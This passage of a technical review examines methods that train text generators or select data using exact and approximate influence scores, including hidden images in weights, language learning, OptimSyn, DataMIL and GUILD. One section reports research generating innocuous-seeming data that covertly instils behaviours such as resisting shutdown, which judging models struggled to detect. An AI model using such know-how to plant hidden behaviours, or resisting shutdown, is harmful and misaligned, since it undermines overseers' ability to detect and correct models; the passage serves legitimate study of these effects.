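Thrush and colleagues tested the Dataset Policy Gradient on five tasks. In each, the generator is Llama 3.2 Instruct with 1 billion parameters, prompted to rephrase a Wikipedia article without losing any content. The prompt never mentions the measurement, so the generator can learn about it only through the rewards.

| Measurement on the target model | Target model | Target steps per reward | Generator updates | Outcome when Adam trained the target |
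|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match to a 21 × 21 QR code in the output weights | GPT-2 | 96 | 200 | A scannable code |
| Match to a 6 × 7 image of "67" in the output weights | GPT-2 | 1, 8 or 96 | 3,840, 480 or 40 | A perfect image, with 96 steps |
| Norm of the output weights | GPT-2 | 1, 8 or 96 | 960, 120 or 10 | A slightly lower norm |
| Loss on German, Spanish, French or Italian stories | Llama 3.2 Instruct | 1 | 120 | Texts in the right language |
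| Loss on a 32-character identifier | Llama 3.2 Instruct | 1 | 360 | Texts that contain the identifier |

GPT-2 has about a tenth as many parameters as Llama 3.2 Instruct. Thrush and colleagues didn't have enough compute to differentiate through several training steps of the larger model.

### Pictures in the weights

A language model's output layer turns its internal state into a score for every possible next token. For the QR code, Thrush and colleagues chose the 21 × 21 block of weights in the upper left corner of GPT-2's output matrix. After training GPT-2 on the generated texts, they read the picture by giving one colour to the weights that had risen and another to those that had fallen.

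Counting correct squares has no useful derivative, so they used a smooth loss instead. If y is 1 for a weight that should rise and −1 for one that should fall, and Δ is the weight's change during training, the loss is

ln(1 + e^(−20yΔ)),

averaged over the 441 weights. It falls as a weight moves further in the right direction. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 96 steps of Adam can move a weight by only about 0.0005, so 20yΔ stays within about 0.01 of zero. Over that range, the loss is practically a straight line. The generator therefore earns almost as much for pushing a correct weight further as for correcting a wrong one.

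Each generator update used 98,304 texts, or about 20 million in total over the experiment. At the end, GPT-2's weight changes formed a QR code that a scanner could read. QR codes include error correction, so a scanner can read one even if some squares are wrong. The experiment ran only once, and the generator wasn't tested on articles it hadn't seen.

The image of "67" has only 42 pixels, so it needed little enough compute to compare different settings. Thrush and colleagues varied the number of target steps per reward but kept the total number of texts at about 3.9 million. They then tested each generator by training GPT-2 for 96 steps on its paraphrases of new articles. Random weight changes would match about half of the pixels.

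Generators did best when their rewards came from several steps of Adam. The generator with one-step rewards did worse, although it received 96 times as many updates as the one with 96-step rewards. Overall, the number of steps correlated only weakly with performance, and longer target runs also tended to make performance more stable. Only 96-step rewards led to a perfect image, on the second attempt. The first came close, so Thrush and colleagues trained the generator again on a different sample of articles. They mention no second attempt for the other settings, so luck may explain part of the difference.

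Two alternatives to the Adam scores failed:

- **SGD scores.** Here SGD trained the target model both for the rewards and in the final test. Thrush and colleagues tried up to 14 learning rates for SGD and did no such tuning for Adam.
- **Dataset-level rewards.** Every text in a training set received the same reward, the measurement itself. This baseline also had its learning rate tuned.

The image depends only on the direction in which each weight moved, so smaller weight changes alone do not explain SGD's failure.

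The successful generator's texts still read like paraphrases. After its last update, it turned an article about the German rally co-driver Timo Gottschalk into a readable career profile with no sign of a hidden image. Some earlier samples were odd. One contained a fragment of program code mid-sentence, and another was a reply saying that no article had been provided.

### A smaller norm

The norm of the output weights is the square root of the sum of their squares, and lowering it involves the whole output matrix instead of a small block. Thrush and colleagues used a quarter as many generator updates as for the "67" image, and again only the Adam scores led to reasonable progress. With one-step rewards, the generator stopped improving early. The norm fell only slightly in every case, because 96 small steps can't change it much.

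The comparison with SGD is less clear here than for the image. The final test also used SGD to train the target model, so a small change in the norm may be due to SGD moving the weights only slightly, as well as to poor texts.

The texts became incoherent as training continued. In samples from the generator with 8-step rewards, the paraphrase of the Gottschalk article was garbled but recognisable after 8 updates. After 48, it was mostly unrelated words, with fragments of code and of other languages. After 120, it still included Gottschalk's name but otherwise made no sense. The reward does not depend on whether a person can read the text, so the method does not guarantee readable paraphrases like those in the "67" experiment.

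### A language the prompt doesn't mention

For the language tasks, Thrush and colleagues used translations of LAMBADA, a collection of short story passages. In each language, they set aside about 2,320 passages for computing rewards and as many for a later test. For each reward, they trained the target model for one Adam step on 1,024 generated texts and measured its loss on the first set of passages. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, that step moves each parameter by at most about a millionth. The target model learns hardly any Spanish from it, but the scores can still rank texts by the direction in which each text pushes the model.

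All four generators learned to write in the right language, according to GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model that served as the judge. The Spanish samples show how this happened for an article about Vardan Bostanjyan, an Armenian politician:

| Generator update | Text |
|---|---|
| 4 | A list of facts about Bostanjyan in English |
| 29 | An invented interview about party politics in English |
| 59 | English fiction with dialogue, in which Bostanjyan is a character |
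| 89 | Fiction that switches between Spanish and English |
| 119 | An almost entirely Spanish story about a woman called Fátima |

The generator learned the style of the LAMBADA passages before their language. Thrush and colleagues describe the result as rephrasing in a new language, but the last sample no longer mentions the politician or includes any of the article's facts. It lowers the loss on Spanish stories, probably more than a faithful translation of the article would.

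They also tried three rewards that don't involve training a target model:

- **Embedding similarity** compares each text with the LAMBADA passages using a program that turns texts into vectors.
- **Edit distance** counts how many single-character changes would turn the text into a passage, and rewards a low count.
- **A language classifier** gives the probability that the text is in the target language.

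None of these reliably taught the generator the right language, and neither did SGD scores or dataset-level rewards. The classifier came closest. After 29 updates, its generator wrote a flawed Spanish biography, but by update 59 it was repeating "el año en el año" ("the year in the year"). Thrush and colleagues saw no such collapse with the Adam scores.

The dataset-level baseline had four training sets per update, so it received only 480 different rewards over the 120 updates, while the Adam scores gave a separate reward to each of about 123,000 texts.

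### An identifier that the generator had never written

The last task replaces the stories with one random 32-character identifier, of the kind that software uses to label files and users. Thrush and colleagues trained the generator for three times as long and tested it without random sampling. The samples for the Bostanjyan article changed as follows:

- After 4 updates, the generator declined the request.
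- After 59, it listed facts from the article.
- After 109, it wrote rows of zeros in the format of an identifier.
- After 159, it wrote an identifier with 25 of the 32 characters in place.
- After 209, it wrote the complete identifier, followed by the solution to an unrelated maths problem.

There are 16³² strings of this length, about 3 × 10³⁸, so the generator could not have found the right one by chance. It could learn the identifier in stages because partial matches were also rewarded. A text that contains a few of the right characters in sequence makes them more likely in the target model, which lowers the loss on the identifier. With SGD scores or dataset-level rewards, the generator never wrote any part of the identifier more often than before.

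### Training on ten million tokens

The language rewards came from a single training step on at most 131,000 tokens. To test whether the texts would help in longer training, Thrush and colleagues had each generator write 10 million tokens, mixed in some general web text, and trained new copies of the model on the result for about 150 steps. The table gives perplexity on the LAMBADA test passages (lower is better). The last column is for the base version of Llama 3.2, which has not been fine-tuned to follow instructions.

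| Training data | German | Spanish | French | Italian | Spanish, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 134 | 204 | 89 | 129 | 163 |
| General web text | 126 | 210 | 90 | 133 | 161 |
| Untrained generator | 141 | 218 | 97 | 145 | 145 |
| Generator with Adam scores | 64 | 31 | 33 | 43 | 20 |
| Generator with SGD scores | 99 | 54 | 48 | 87 | 34 |
| Generator with dataset-level rewards | 132 | 229 | 97 | 138 | 151 |
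| Generator with embedding rewards | 135 | 207 | 95 | 135 | 164 |
| Generator with edit-distance rewards | 131 | 213 | 94 | 138 | 163 |
| Generator with classifier rewards | 128 | 368 | 91 | 211 | 311 |
| Real LAMBADA passages | 44 | 18 | 22 | 30 | 14 |

Texts from the untrained generator didn't help the Instruct model, so extra training on Wikipedia paraphrases alone doesn't explain the improvement. Real LAMBADA passages still worked best. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so taking logarithms of the perplexities in the table gives the losses. For Spanish, real passages lowered the loss by ln(204/18) ≈ 2.4, and the Adam generator's texts lowered it by ln(204/31) ≈ 1.9, or 77% as much. Across the four languages, texts from the Adam generators achieved 66% to 77% of the reduction from real passages, and those from the SGD generators achieved 27% to 55%.

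The texts also worked outside the setting that produced the rewards. The rewards came from a version of Llama 3.2 Instruct written in JAX, a machine learning library, while the 10-million-token runs used PyTorch and a slightly different measure of performance. The base model improved about as much as the Instruct model, although none of the rewards came from it. But Meta made the Instruct model by fine-tuning the base model, so this result doesn't show that the texts would work on an unrelated model.

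### Lower perplexity in the wrong language

The SGD generators never learned to write in the right language, but their texts lowered the Spanish perplexity from 204 to 54. Thrush and colleagues mention this result without explaining it. They also describe the SGD generators as unsuccessful even when they later trained the target model with Adam, as they did for the results in the table. That description is too harsh for the language tasks, where these generators did much better than all the other baselines.

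The most likely explanation is that the SGD generators learned the style of the passages. The Adam generator wrote English fiction before it wrote Spanish fiction, and English stories may make a model better at predicting Spanish ones. An Instruct model tends to write answers and lists, so training on dialogue and narrative could help in any language. The SGD generators' texts might also have mixed languages, or contained enough foreign words to help but too few for the judge to count them as Spanish. The published samples include none from the SGD generators, so neither explanation has been checked. Training the model on English LAMBADA passages and measuring its perplexity on the Spanish ones would test the style explanation directly.

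This result also means that a drop in the measurement is weak evidence that a generator learned what its designers intended. The language judge and the perplexity test give conflicting results for the SGD generators because they measure different things, and the rewards depended only on the loss.

### Was exactness what mattered?

The SGD experiments show that exact scores are not sufficient to train the generator. The SGD scores are exact too, because each is the true derivative for a target model that trains with SGD. In the two weight tasks where Thrush and colleagues tried SGD, they also used it to train the target in the final test, so the scores matched the training procedure, but the generators still failed. Thrush and colleagues conclude from this failure that full metagradients are critical to training the generator, which is a broader claim than their experiments support.

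The language and identifier tasks don't show that differentiating through a long training run is necessary either. Their rewards come from a single training step, so the SGD score is just a gradient dot product, which had already done poorly on language models in Grosse and colleagues' tests. Tuning the SGD learning rate could hardly improve these rewards, because the learning rate multiplies all the scores by nearly the same factor, which GRPO cancels.

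The one-step Adam score is a dot product with a separate multiplier for each coordinate, and with ε = 10⁻⁸ alone, a few coordinates could dominate it. Thrush and colleagues also added ε_root = 10⁻⁹ inside Adam's square root. Since √ε_root is about 3,000 times larger than ε, it largely determines the multiplier, which becomes approximately

ε_root / (g² + ε_root)^(3/2),

where g is the batch gradient on that coordinate.

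| Size of the batch gradient | Multiplier with ε alone | Multiplier with ε_root added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000,000 | 32,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9,800 | 32,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 27,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 870 |
| 10⁻² | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The multiplier is now nearly constant for gradients up to about 10⁻⁵ and falls steeply above that. As a rough example, if the batch gradient of a billion-parameter model has a length of 1, its typical entry is 1/√10⁹, or about 3 × 10⁻⁵, where the multiplier is a third of its maximum. The Adam score would then draw on much of the model and mainly discount the coordinates where the batch gradient is large. The actual gradients may be larger or smaller.

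This rescaling may be what the SGD scores lacked. One test would be to reward a generator with approximate scores that rescale the gradients as Adam does but leave out other parts of the derivative. Thrush and colleagues did not try this. The result would matter little for one-step rewards, where the exact Adam score takes hardly more computation than a dot product, but more for longer runs. The only evidence that differentiating through several steps helps comes from the "67" and norm tasks, which used a small model and very few repeated runs.

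### Extensions since April 2026

No independent rerun of the five experiments appears to have been published by early December 2026. In the talk *Creating and detecting subliminal learning effects on demand*, Potts (2026), one of the method's developers, presents DPG as a tool for studying subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a behaviour from examples that seem unrelated to it. With DPG, researchers can choose the effect in advance and then study which examples cause it.

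*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, by researchers at Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, extends the method to behaviours that have no derivative. The researchers chose eight, such as resisting shutdown and answering as if in the nineteenth century. A language model can judge whether an answer shows one of these behaviours, but its judgement is not differentiable. The researchers therefore wrote answers that show the behaviour and neutral answers to the same questions, and measured how much higher the target model's average log-probability per token is for the first kind.

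The generator, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, rewrote answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange without being told the behaviour. The researchers discarded source texts that contained any word from a list of giveaways, and gave no credit for rewrites that contained one. For each behaviour, they then drew 256 datasets of 150 examples and fine-tuned a fresh model on each dataset. Each run took about 76 steps, although the rewards had come from a single step.

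Of the 2,048 datasets, 882 (43%) made the model show the intended behaviour more often than before and passed the remaining checks. This success rate probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers later found that ordinary fine-tuning data also passed the threshold for some behaviours. They adopted a stricter threshold for their next release.

A preliminary experiment gives a better idea of what the rewards added. Its target behaviour was recommending academic careers, on a scale from 0 to 1:

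| Generator | Average behaviour score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.04–0.05 |
| Trained only to make the academic answers more probable | 0.095 |
| Trained to make them more probable than the neutral answers | 0.156 |

The source texts mattered even more. When the generator rewrote general instruction data or chat logs instead of Stack Exchange answers, the scores were 0.029 and 0.034, no better than without training. In all eight main experiments, the behaviour weakened before the generator's training ended while the measurement kept improving, so the researchers used earlier versions of the generators.

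The target behaviours were hard to identify from the finished datasets. Three OpenAI models read each dataset and tried to pick its target behaviour from the list of eight. All three did worse on the DPG datasets than on those from the other main search methods, which included an evolutionary search and rewriting by a model told to adopt the behaviour.

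## Approximate influence rewards, data weighting and filtering

The Dataset Policy Gradient uses exact influence scores to train a generator. Other methods reward a generator with approximate scores that take less compute, or use scores without a generator to reweight a fixed pool of examples or decide which data to collect. These uses require different kinds of accuracy. GRPO mainly needs the outputs for one prompt to be ranked correctly, while reweighting can work with just the sign of each score.

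Even weak scores meet these requirements more often than chance. If the scores and the true effects have bell-shaped distributions and a correlation of ρ, they put two examples in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

The formula gives 58% for ρ = 0.25, roughly the LDS of TRAK and EK-FAC on CIFAR-10, and 91% for ρ = 0.96, the LDS of MAGIC. If both distributions are centred on zero, it also gives the probability that a score has the right sign.

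### Rewarding a writer of rubrics

*OPTIMSYN* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses approximate influence scores to train a language model that writes rubrics. Each rubric lists standards for a question and answer about a document, such as how much of the text the question should draw on. A second, much larger model uses the document and the rubric to write the question and answer. Training changes only the rubric writer, so the larger model can be one whose weights are not public, such as GPT-4.1.

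The procedure goes as follows:

1. Let the untrained rubric writer and the larger model produce some question-answer pairs, and fine-tune the target model on a tenth of them. This warm-up fills Adam's running averages.
2. Sample five rubrics for each document, and generate one pair from each rubric.
3. Score each pair on the warmed-up target model, and scale the scores to between 0 and 1.
4. Give a reward of −0.1 to any pair that fails automatic checks of its format, content and safety.
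5. Update the rubric writer with GRPO.

The score comes from LESS, the gradient-based method for choosing fine-tuning data:

Σ η_t cos(∇ℓ_val(θ_t), Γ(z, θ_t)).

The sum is over the warm-up's checkpoints, and η_t is the average learning rate. Γ is the Adam update, before the minus sign, for a batch containing only the new pair z. A positive score means this update would lower the validation loss, so the sign is the opposite of an influence score's.

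This estimator accounts for Adam but leaves out everything that happens after the step. It also scores each pair separately, so a thousand pairs that teach the same fact can all get a high reward. The cosine also depends only on direction. Suppose the validation gradient is (1, 0), and two pairs have Adam directions of (0.1, 0) and (3, 1). The first gets a cosine of 1 and the second 0.95, although the second step would lower the validation loss about 30 times as much.

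In return, the scores take little computation, because the target model doesn't have to train on each new batch. Fan and colleagues processed about 20,000 samples in ten hours on eight H200 GPUs.

OptimSyn tests its method on humanities and medicine, with Qwen3-8B-Base as the target model. The table compares accuracy on each test before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on OptimSyn's data, and after fine-tuning on the existing dataset that did best on that test.

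| Test | Base model | OptimSyn | Best existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humanities** | | | |
| MMLU-Pro (history) | 22.8 | 57.0 | 52.8 |
| SuperGPQA (history) | 20.8 | 26.1 | 24.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.7 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 35.6 | 75.7 | 76.3 |
| HellaSwag | 35.7 | 78.1 | 83.0 |
| DROP | 45.7 | 65.4 | 62.5 |
| **Medicine** | | | |
| MMLU-Pro (health) | 46.0 | 57.0 | 60.5 |
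| SuperGPQA (health) | 28.1 | 38.3 | 35.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10.4 | 10.8 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench | 70.1 | 74.8 | 80.4 |
| PubMedQA | 65.9 | 80.7 | 85.4 |
| MedQA | 51.5 | 58.8 | 58.8 |

OptimSyn improved on the base model in every test, but it beat all the existing datasets in only four of the twelve. The paper describes the method as decisively ahead on the medical versions of Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, but its results contradict this. The last column is a demanding standard, though, because different datasets win on different tests.

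The MedQA result is also not independent, because the rewards came from the same MedQA test questions used in the evaluation. The rubric writer was therefore trained to lower the loss on those questions, even though the target model never trained on them.

Fan and colleagues replaced the influence reward with three measures of text quality and kept the rest of the setup the same. This comparison gives better evidence for the influence scores themselves. The averages below leave out MedQA in the last column.

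| Signal for choosing rubrics and data | Average of six medical tests | Average without MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.3 | 44.1 |
| Similarity to educational web text | 47.8 | 46.0 |
| A language model's quality comparisons | 48.5 | 47.1 |
| Combined ratings of professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness | 50.1 | 49.7 |
| Influence | 53.4 | 52.3 |

Influence did best with or without MedQA. However, none of the comparisons includes data from the untrained rubric writer, so it's unclear how much of the improvement over the base model came from reinforcement learning.

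The gains also appeared when the target model was Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 4B or Qwen3 14B. All the Qwen3 models used data from the same trained rubric writer. When GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced the larger model that writes the questions, the results were still better than the base model's on nearly all tests.

The choice of validation questions strongly affected the results. With 100 random MedQA questions instead of all 1,273, the six-test average was 46.7, hardly better than the base model. It was 50.5 with 100 questions that covered a broad range of skills, and 53.3 with 800 random questions. A more exact derivative would not fix a validation set that poorly represents the intended task.

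Fan and colleagues also checked whether the scores predict accuracy. They drew random subsets of 2,000 or 4,000 generated pairs, fine-tuned a model on each subset and compared the model's accuracy with the subset's total score. A quadratic curve explained 57% of the variation in accuracy for the smaller subsets and 54% for the larger ones, and accuracy levelled off at high scores. This supports using the scores to rank random subsets, but it doesn't test them on the more unusual data that further optimization might produce.

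An earlier method, *Montessori-Instruct* (2024), trains the generator itself. It pairs generated examples that help the target model with ones that don't, then uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to make the generator more likely to produce the helpful kind. DPO learns directly from these pairs and doesn't use how much more helpful one example is than the other.

When Fan and colleagues re-ran Montessori-Instruct with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen generator, the target model averaged 45.1 on the six medical tests, slightly below the base model. An intermediate variant reached 48.3 and OptimSyn reached 50.2. Because Fan and colleagues implemented the competing method themselves, these results are weak evidence that training a rubric writer is generally better than training the generator.

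### Changing how often to use each example

If the training examples already exist, there is no need for reinforcement learning. Metagradient descent, which Engstrom and colleagues introduced along with REPLAY, changes the dataset directly. It gives each example in a pool a count c_i, the number of copies in the training set, and repeats three steps:

1. Train a model on the current dataset.
2. Compute the metagradient g of the target loss with respect to extra weight on every example in the pool.
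3. Update a random fraction p of the counts by c ← c − sign(g), without letting any count fall below zero.

Suppose four examples have counts of 1, 0, 2 and 1 and metagradient entries of −0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.001. If the random draw selects all but the third, the new counts are 2, 1, 2 and 0. The second example enters the dataset although the model had not trained on it. It has a metagradient entry because the extra weight at one late training step covers the whole pool. The fourth example drops out although its entry is almost zero.

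The update uses only signs, so it doesn't need scores on the right scale. It also recomputes the metagradient after each change, so it can account for redundancy, such as when adding copies of one example makes similar ones less useful.

As a side effect, the dataset tends to grow, because a helpful example can always gain a copy but a harmful one with a count of zero has none to lose. In their larger experiment, Engstrom and colleagues eventually held the size of each part of the dataset constant, adding the examples with the best scores and removing those with the worst. This worked better than choosing at random among examples whose scores had the right sign, which suggests that the sizes of the scores were useful, as well as their signs.

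That experiment used DataComp-small, a competition to choose training data for a model that matches images with text. The competition fixes the model and training procedure, provides a pool of 12.8 million image-text pairs, and scores entries by their average result on 38 tasks. About a fifth of the pool was no longer available online. Metagradient descent overtook the previous best method after only a few updates. Its improvement over that method was about as large as that method's improvement over using the unfiltered pool. The target loss used examples from most of the 38 tasks, separate from the test examples, so the selection was tailored to the benchmark.

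In a second experiment, Engstrom and colleagues selected instruction data for Gemma-2B from a pool of 270,679 examples.

| Training data | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Selected by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Selected by metagradient descent | 36.7% | 42.5% |

The 1.5 percentage point gain on BIG-Bench Hard is uncertain. The test has 920 questions, so the gain is about 14 questions, and each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. The smaller gain on MMLU is more convincing because that test has 18,721 questions and a sampling error of about 0.4 points.

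The target losses used only 23 questions for BIG-Bench Hard and 57 for MMLU. With hundreds of thousands of counts to adjust, the method started to overfit. The loss on the target questions fell faster than the loss on separate validation questions. Engstrom and colleagues therefore used the validation questions to choose when to stop.

*DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) uses metagradients to train a scoring model instead of adjusting a separate weight for every example. If the scoring model has parameters φ and gives example i the weight w_i, the chain rule gives

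dΦ/dφ = Σ τ_i · dw_i/dφ.

The scoring model is trained on the influence scores and can then rate new examples without another backward pass through training. Errors in individual scores can average out over many similar examples. But the scoring model's ratings can depend only on information in its input. If the input is a single example, the rating can't account for a hundred near-copies already in the dataset.

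### Choosing robot demonstrations

Robots often learn by imitating recordings of a person operating them. These recordings are expensive to collect, and training on recordings from other robots or tasks may worsen the robot's performance. *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj et al., 2025) uses influence scores to select recordings from large existing collections.

Researchers care about how often the robot succeeds, but the success rate has no useful derivative, and measuring it takes many physical trials. They therefore use the loss on a few demonstrations of the target task instead. An exact score is then the derivative of this loss, not of the success rate.

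They also differentiate through only the last 100 training steps, out of 2,100 or 5,100 in the larger experiments. To reduce noise, they score segments of 15 time steps or whole recordings instead of single moments, and average the scores over 20 to 30 rounds of metagradient descent.

In one test, DataMIL selected a tenth of 4,500 simulated demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of household tasks, to help train a robot model on ten new tasks. The model's average success rate was 37.8%, compared with 27.7% with all the data and 36.4% with the best method that selects data by similarity. DataMIL's lead over the similarity methods was slight, and it came first in only two of the ten tasks.

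The differences were larger on physical robots, for which DataMIL selected 1% or less of Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings from many laboratories.

| Robot and task | Trials | Random selection | Best similarity method | DataMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm, ball | 14 | 35.7% | 57.1% | 50.0% |
| Franka arm, pouch | 17 | 17.6% | 41.2% | 70.6% |
| Tiago robot, sink | 39 | 43.6% | 46.2% | 64.1% |
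| Franka arm, three household tasks | 32 | 26.6% | 50.0% | 59.4% |

DataMIL succeeded in 61.0% of trials on average across the four settings, while no single similarity method averaged more than 40.0%. Each result comes from one trained model and a small number of trials, so the individual percentages are rough. The Tiago result is notable because the collection contained no recordings of that robot.

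The highest- and lowest-scoring recordings usually looked alike. Two similar scenes can contain different actions, and imitating the wrong one increases the loss. A method that compares only images can't distinguish these cases, but influence scores also depend on the actions.

DataMIL filters existing recordings, while *GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores to decide which demonstrations to record next. A vision-language model proposes tasks that might help with the target task, and people or scripted programs record a few demonstrations of each. MAGIC then scores every recording by its effect on the loss for the target task. The researchers average the scores for each proposed task, collect another small batch for the task with the best average, and compute the scores again. The vision-language model periodically receives the ranking and proposes more tasks.

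This requires predicting the value of recordings that don't exist yet. The average score measures how the loss would respond to slightly more weight on the existing recordings, and GUILD treats this as the value of another recording of the same task. Small batches of 6 to 20 recordings limit the extrapolation. Recomputing the scores also lets a task's value fall once the dataset has enough recordings of it.

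In simulation, GUILD matched or beat every other automatic method on three target tasks. On physical robots, across four target tasks with 20 trials each, it improved average performance by about 25% over collecting the same amount of data evenly across the proposed tasks. GUILD also averaged higher than two experts with four to five years of robotics experience, who chose what to record using the same initial information.

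Exploring new tasks also affected the results. When the vision-language model received only the ranking, it tended to propose similar tasks again. On one simulated task, having it make some proposals without the ranking raised the success rate from 50.7% to 56.9%. Better scores could not have identified useful tasks that the model had never proposed.

Average scores did not consistently track success rates. Across datasets from the different collection methods, the rank correlation between the two was 0.75 and 0.78 for two simulated tasks, but −0.23 for the third. Success rates on the third task varied little, so noise could easily change their ranking. The comparison also doesn't separate errors in the scores from cases where a lower loss fails to make the robot more successful.

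### Filtering experience in reinforcement learning

Robots that learn by imitation train on a fixed set of recordings. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so removing one attempt can change which attempts it makes later.

Suppose an agent finds a key by chance, learns to pick it up, and then spends the rest of training in the room behind a locked door. A score for the immediate update measures what the agent learned about the key but leaves out what it later learned in the room. Differentiating through the whole recorded run includes the first discovery's effect on later parameters, but it still holds the later experience fixed, as if the agent would have entered the room without the key. That assumption becomes less realistic over a longer horizon, and the linearization errors of ordinary training also build up.

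*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) limits attribution to the most recent batch of experience. It compares the gradient of each record with the gradient of a target such as the expected return, drops the most harmful records before the update, and repeats this for the next batch. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) uses influence to choose training problems for language models. It estimates influence scores from answers collected in advance, so it doesn't need to generate new ones for every candidate problem. The estimates can become outdated as the model learns, because its current answers may differ from the stored ones.

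### Exact and approximate scores on the same task

The Gemma-2B experiment is the closest of these to a direct comparison, because metagradient descent and LESS selected data from the same pool for the same two tests. Metagradient descent did better on both, but exactness is only one possible reason. It updated its selection repeatedly, while LESS selected once. Engstrom and colleagues also tuned the final training runs for each method, so the learning rates and values of ε_root differed. Using LESS scores in the metagradient descent update, with everything else unchanged, would isolate the effect of exactness.

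DataMIL compares metagradient scores with scores fitted to the results of retraining. To get the retraining scores, Dass and colleagues trained 10,000 small models on random tenths of the data and used linear regression to estimate each recording's contribution. On four simulated tasks, they then selected the highest-scoring tenth of the data under each method. The retraining scores led to slightly higher success rates, but selecting data by either method far outperformed training on all of it.

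One likely reason is that the selection removed 90% of the data, a much larger change than a metagradient describes, whereas the regression scores came from models trained on datasets of about the final size. This comparison is also imperfect, because the two methods worked best with different loss functions and the metagradients covered only the last 100 steps. The regression took 60 to 70 GPU-hours but used the same 10,000 models for all 50 benchmark tasks. The metagradient scores took about one hour per task.

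The corresponding experiment for training a generator would reward one copy with exact scores and another with approximate scores, using the same target model, prompts and measurement. Fan and colleagues compared influence with measures of text quality but not with exact scores, and Thrush and colleagues compared exact scores with rewards that don't use influence, so we can't combine their results to determine how much a generator gains from exact rather than approximate scores.

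## What happens when the score becomes the objective

A high LDS means that the scores accurately predict the effect of training on random subsets of existing data. A generator trained with the scores as its reward moves away from that data, because it writes more of the kinds of text that score highest. The scores then need to be accurate for the highest-scoring texts, and random subsets hardly test that.

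Scores can correlate almost perfectly with true effects and still rank the wrong texts highest. Suppose 98,304 texts have true effects with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and each score equals the true effect, except that one text in 10,000 scores 10 too high. The variance of this error is about 0.0001 × 10² = 0.01, so the scores still correlate with the true effects at 1/√1.01, or 0.995. But the ten or so overscored texts have scores of around 10, while the best of the others reaches about 4.4, so the overscored texts take all the top places even though their average effect is zero. If they share a feature that the generator can learn, it will write more texts with that feature, and the scoring error will become common.

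### Random and systematic error

Random errors in the reward slow the generator's training but don't bias it. The policy gradient multiplies each reward by ∇log π_ψ(x), which averages to zero, so an error independent of the text also contributes zero on average.

Suppose texts in style A truly help 0.1 more than texts in style B, and each reward has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Comparing one text of each style favours B 47% of the time. With 10,000 of each, the standard error of the difference is 0.014, so A's advantage is clear. But if the rewards for B are also 0.2 too high on average, B appears better by 0.1, and more samples increase confidence in the wrong answer.

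Errors in the score tend to average out when their source changes between updates. In DPG, each text shares its training run with different texts at each update, so errors due to a particular mixture tend to cancel. The target model's starting parameters, its optimizer, the number of training steps and the test questions stay the same, so the generator can learn to exploit errors that come from these. Metagradient descent overfitted its few dozen target questions in this way, even though its scores were exact.

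### Repeating a good example

Repeating an example is the simplest way to push its score beyond the range where it is accurate. In the dataset 1, 2, 9, the mean is 4 and the score of the 9 is 5/3. Adding three more copies of the 9 raises the mean to 39/6 = 6.5, whereas extrapolating from the score gives a rise of 5, to 9.

| Extra copies of the 9 | Mean predicted from the original score | Actual mean | Recomputed score of each 9 |
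|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 5.67 | 5.25 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 9.00 | 6.50 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 20.67 | 7.85 | 0.09 |

The mean can never exceed 9, but the prediction has no limit. An LDS test on this dataset would not include such cases, because it only lowers weights from 1 to 0, while adding three copies of an example raises its weight to 4.

Recomputing the score after each copy removes most of the error. The three predictions become 5.67, 6.19 and 6.60, compared with actual means of 5.25, 6.00 and 6.50. Recomputing also shows when to stop adding copies. If the aim is a mean of 6, the recomputed score of the 9 is positive at first, zero after two extra copies and negative after that, while the original score stays positive however many copies are added.

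DPG recomputes its scores at every generator update, on new texts and a reset target model, so each set of scores only has to be accurate for a small change in the generator. Thrush and colleagues' theorem likewise concerns the gradient at the current generator, not the total effect of many updates.

Recomputing has limits, though, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group, so the advantages don't shrink when the scores do. In a group of three 9s and one 1, each 9 gets an advantage of 0.58 whether the scores differ by 8 or by 0.008. The generator keeps moving towards 9s at full strength until all four outputs are the same or the scores change order.

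The scores also account for repetition only within one target run. In the language experiments, each target run was a single step on 1,024 texts, while the final datasets of 10 million tokens contained at least 78,000 texts. A fact that is new to the target model in every short run may already be well learned a tenth of the way through training on a final dataset.

Recomputing the score can't correct an error that recurs at every update, such as one caused by using a formula for the wrong optimizer. Penalizing the generator for moving away from its original version would limit how far it could exploit such an error, but DPG's experiments set this penalty to zero. A strong penalty would also have made the 32-character identifier harder to learn, because the original generator had practically no chance of writing it.

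### A wrong score or an incomplete measurement

Generated data can disappoint people for two reasons. The score may be wrong about how much the data will improve the measurement, or it may be right but the measurement leaves out something people wanted. Retraining on the data shows which happened, because the measurement improves less than predicted only if the score was wrong.

| Result | Did the measurement improve? | Likely cause |
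|---|---|---|
| Incoherent text from the generator that lowered the weight norm | Yes, slightly | The norm doesn't depend on readability |
| Texts in the wrong language that lowered Spanish perplexity | Yes | The loss doesn't record which language the training texts are in |
| A Spanish story that dropped the article's facts | Yes | Loss on fiction doesn't depend on those facts |
| Behaviours that weakened late in the generator's training | Yes | The probability of prepared answers is not the behaviour itself |
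| Early plateau in the norm with one-step rewards | Only at first | A score for one step may mispredict 96 steps |

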